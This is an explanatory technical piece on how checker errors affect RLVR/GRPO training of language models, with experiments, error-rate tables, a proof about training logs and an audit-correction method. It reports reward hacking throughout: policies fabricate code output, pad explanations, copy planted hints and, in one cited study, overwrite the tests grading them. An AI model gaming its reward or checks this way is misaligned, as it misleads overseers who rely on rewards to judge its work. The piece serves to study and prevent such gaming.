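*J* equals the chance that the checker accepts a right response minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the example, *J* is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that accepts everything has a *J* of 0.

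*J* depends on what the designer means by "right". A word-count check can have a *J* of 1 for length and about 0 for truth. Its *J* for truth can be negative if, for example, a 300-word minimum rejects short, accurate biographies and accepts longer ones with invented details.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how *J* affects GRPO when errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is right. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate, so the difference is *J*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which doesn't change this difference, and divides by the standard deviation *σ*, so the average advantage of right responses is *J*/*σ* higher than that of wrong ones. When 10% of responses are right, this gap is about 2.49 for the checker in the example and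 3.33 for a perfect one.

If *x* is the share of responses that are wrong and *η* is the learning rate, their simplified model of training gives:

d*x*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *x*²(1 − *x*)²

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so wrong responses become rarer if *J* is positive and more common if it is negative. In the model, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy, but training takes longer when *J* is low.

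To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
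| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* had the predicted effect. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the results don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues call them especially dangerous. But their formula suggests this depends on the policy. When 12.8% of responses are right, the gap *J*/*σ* is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When 90% are right, the order reverses, and the gaps are about 0.68 and 1.76 respectively. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also covers training on code with random errors, warns against generalizing from such comparisons about which kind of error is worse. Its best reward was 0.896 with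 5% false positives and 50% false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped, a small difference between single runs.

Some models can learn despite random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though *J* was still 0.4. So a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that training will work.

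### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

Researchers disagree about how dangerous checker errors are. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts studies in which training works despite these errors with studies in which training amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the kind of error. A policy can learn to write whatever a checker consistently accepts by mistake, but it can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

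Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the training checker and still measure the policy's true accuracy.

Moderate random errors in the checker slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Consistent false negatives had a similar effect. When the checker rejected right answers written with a certain LaTeX marker, the policy stopped using the marker and kept learning. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved.

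Consistent false positives were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then passed, so GRPO had little left to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker and 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", but fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

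The two words had different effects on the policy's answers. It could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use the word "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a correct checker would give to responses containing the word. Suppose four of eight responses are right, so that right ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the word appears in one right response and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Common patterns with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value tended to cause a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value usually faded.

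The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One comparison used a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it trained the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. *J* measured before training can be a poor predictor too. If the policy learns to trigger a false positive every time, *J* falls to 0 or below, however high it was at the start.

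Using a correct checker on one training step in ten mostly prevented a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty checker, along with correct reasoning.

An audit of the untrained policy can miss such an error because the policy doesn't make it yet, so designers should also test the checker on bad responses they write themselves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a systematic version of this test, in which each checker chose between better and worse explanations of a decision.

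*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* examined a checker that tested whether an explanation included enough reasons to settle the decision, but ignored irrelevant ones. The checker preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against it raised the checker's score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight factors when only three mattered. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The test before training predicted the type of failure, but not its severity. The checker did harm in all ten repeat experiments, though the harm was clearly larger than chance in only seven.

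### Error rates of LLM judges and rubrics

LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers, whereas answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that an LLM judge had a *J* of only 0.50 on one math test, compared with 0.90 for a rule-based checker. They also give rates for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. The rubric figures below compare a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models, not with human labels.

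| Checker and task | False positives | False negatives | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, math | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, math | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak LLM judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak LLM judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Not every learned checker is too generous, as the reward model shows. Judges also vary widely in accuracy on difficult cases. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the average of a judge's accuracy on items that should pass and items that should fail ranged from 56% to 85% across 18 judges, which corresponds to a *J* between 0.11 and 0.70.

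A checker's error rates can change with the responses it grades. A judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An audit should therefore report errors separately by difficulty. Responses designed to mislead a judge can raise its false positive rate much further, and larger judges aren't reliably harder to mislead.

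Because judges make similar mistakes, adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones would. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. An audit that uses a second LLM to label the responses may therefore miss errors that both models make.

Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But an accurate judge doesn't make up for a bad rubric. When researchers trained a policy on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, yet judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Checking only whether the judge had applied the rubric correctly would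 not have revealed this problem.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a team can't, in general, replace labeling with a search for signs of trouble in its training logs. They assume that the checker never changes and never rejects a right response. The result holds even if the logs include every prompt, response, verdict, probability and update, provided they contain no other information about which responses are right.

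The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted response is right and one in which some are wrong. Training starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices in both. The policy therefore writes the same responses, the checker gives the same verdicts, and GRPO makes the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two training records are identical, and any alarm based on the record goes off in both worlds or in neither. This extends the argument about Leon Wildes's year of death from a single text to a whole training run.

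Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify them. Imagine another pair of worlds in which every accepted response that is right in one is wrong in the other. Any guess about whether a particular accepted response is right will be correct in only one of the worlds. For the same reason, no rule that uses only the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making right responses rarer. An update that does so in one world makes right responses rarer in the other, without making accepted errors rarer. This applies to the KL penalty too, since it doesn't depend on which responses are right.

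Moya and colleagues' result rules out only a guarantee that a monitor will work whatever the truth is. Someone who reads the logged responses and knows when Wildes died, which the record doesn't show, can exclude one of the worlds. A sudden drop in response length can also be a useful warning if the designer knows that good answers to those prompts are long.

### Using audits to correct training

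The same paper describes a way to use audit labels during training. Let *g* be the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and *h* the direction that does the same for accepted errors. The method, called projected audit correction, subtracts the part of *h* that is at right angles to *g*:

update = *g* − *λ*(*h* − (*g*·*h* / *g*·*g*) *g*)

The correction doesn't change the acceptance rate over a very small step. Since the checker accepts every right response, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to right responses. The correction works only if *λ* is large enough to outweigh the reward's push toward errors, and if *h* isn't parallel to *g*. The labels must also be correct and keep covering the errors the policy makes. If auditors label a random quarter of the accepted responses, each error they find counts four times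 in the estimate of *h*.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers the checker would reject, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table shows averages over five runs, measured on new problems.

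| Training | Accepted (%) | Right (%) | Accepted but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

With ordinary GRPO, the reward curve looked excellent while the model almost stopped giving right answers. The checker rewarded right answers and copied hints equally, but copied hints were more common from the start, and the experiment had no KL penalty. In a simple case that Moya and colleagues analyze, with one response of each kind, the more common of two accepted responses becomes even more common relative to the other. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that when the usual objective includes a KL penalty, two responses with the same reward have the same relative odds at the optimum as in the reference model.

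Auditing a quarter of the responses took only 72 labels per run on average. A simpler correction that subtracted all of *h* did at least as well by the end, but with full auditing it was only 65.6% correct after five rounds, compared with 85.0% for the projected version.

These results show that a few labels can be very effective, but the task was unusually favorable. Moya and colleagues put the loophole in every prompt, and a program supplied perfect labels, but a person auditing a biography has to consult sources. At the earlier estimate of about $4 per response, 72 labels would cost under $300, but a longer run on varied questions would need many more.

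### Can a policy game a program?

Some researchers have argued that program-computed rewards can't be gamed. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite a paper that calls exact matching "unhackable".

The argument is partly right. A policy can't change the result a fixed program gives for a particular text, and programs that match final answers accept few wrong ones, which leaves little to exploit. Policies also leave some loopholes unused. In one experiment, weak Python tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another, models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so without first seeing examples.

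But a program can apply its rule perfectly even if the rule is a poor substitute for the task. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, "config" satisfied the word-repetition rule, and in Moya's experiment the last two digits did match. A policy can game a program whenever the rule accepts wrong responses and the policy produces them often enough for GRPO to reinforce them. This rarely happens when the rule matches the final answer to a math problem, but it happens easily when the rule checks format and the goal is a true biography. Each combination of rule, task and policy therefore has to be tested to see how hard the reward is to game.

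The evidence on training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most covered math. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, so training larger models may expose loopholes that did not appear in these studies.

### What to report beside a reward curve

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for RLVR experiments. Combined with the audit described above, it suggests publishing the following with any reward curve:

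- The checker's name, version and settings, and how often it fails to return a verdict
- What the auditors counted as right, who they were, and how many responses they labeled
- Both error rates with confidence intervals, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training
- The policy's accuracy on audited responses at several points, plotted beside the reward
- The checker's verdicts on deliberately bad responses, such as empty, padded or copied ones
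- Response length and the share of abstentions
- Results from several runs and more than one model family, including a run with random rewards

The run with random rewards is useful because a model's score can rise even when the rewards have a *J* of 0. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a math test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. A team that tested only this model could have credited a useless checker with most of the improvement.
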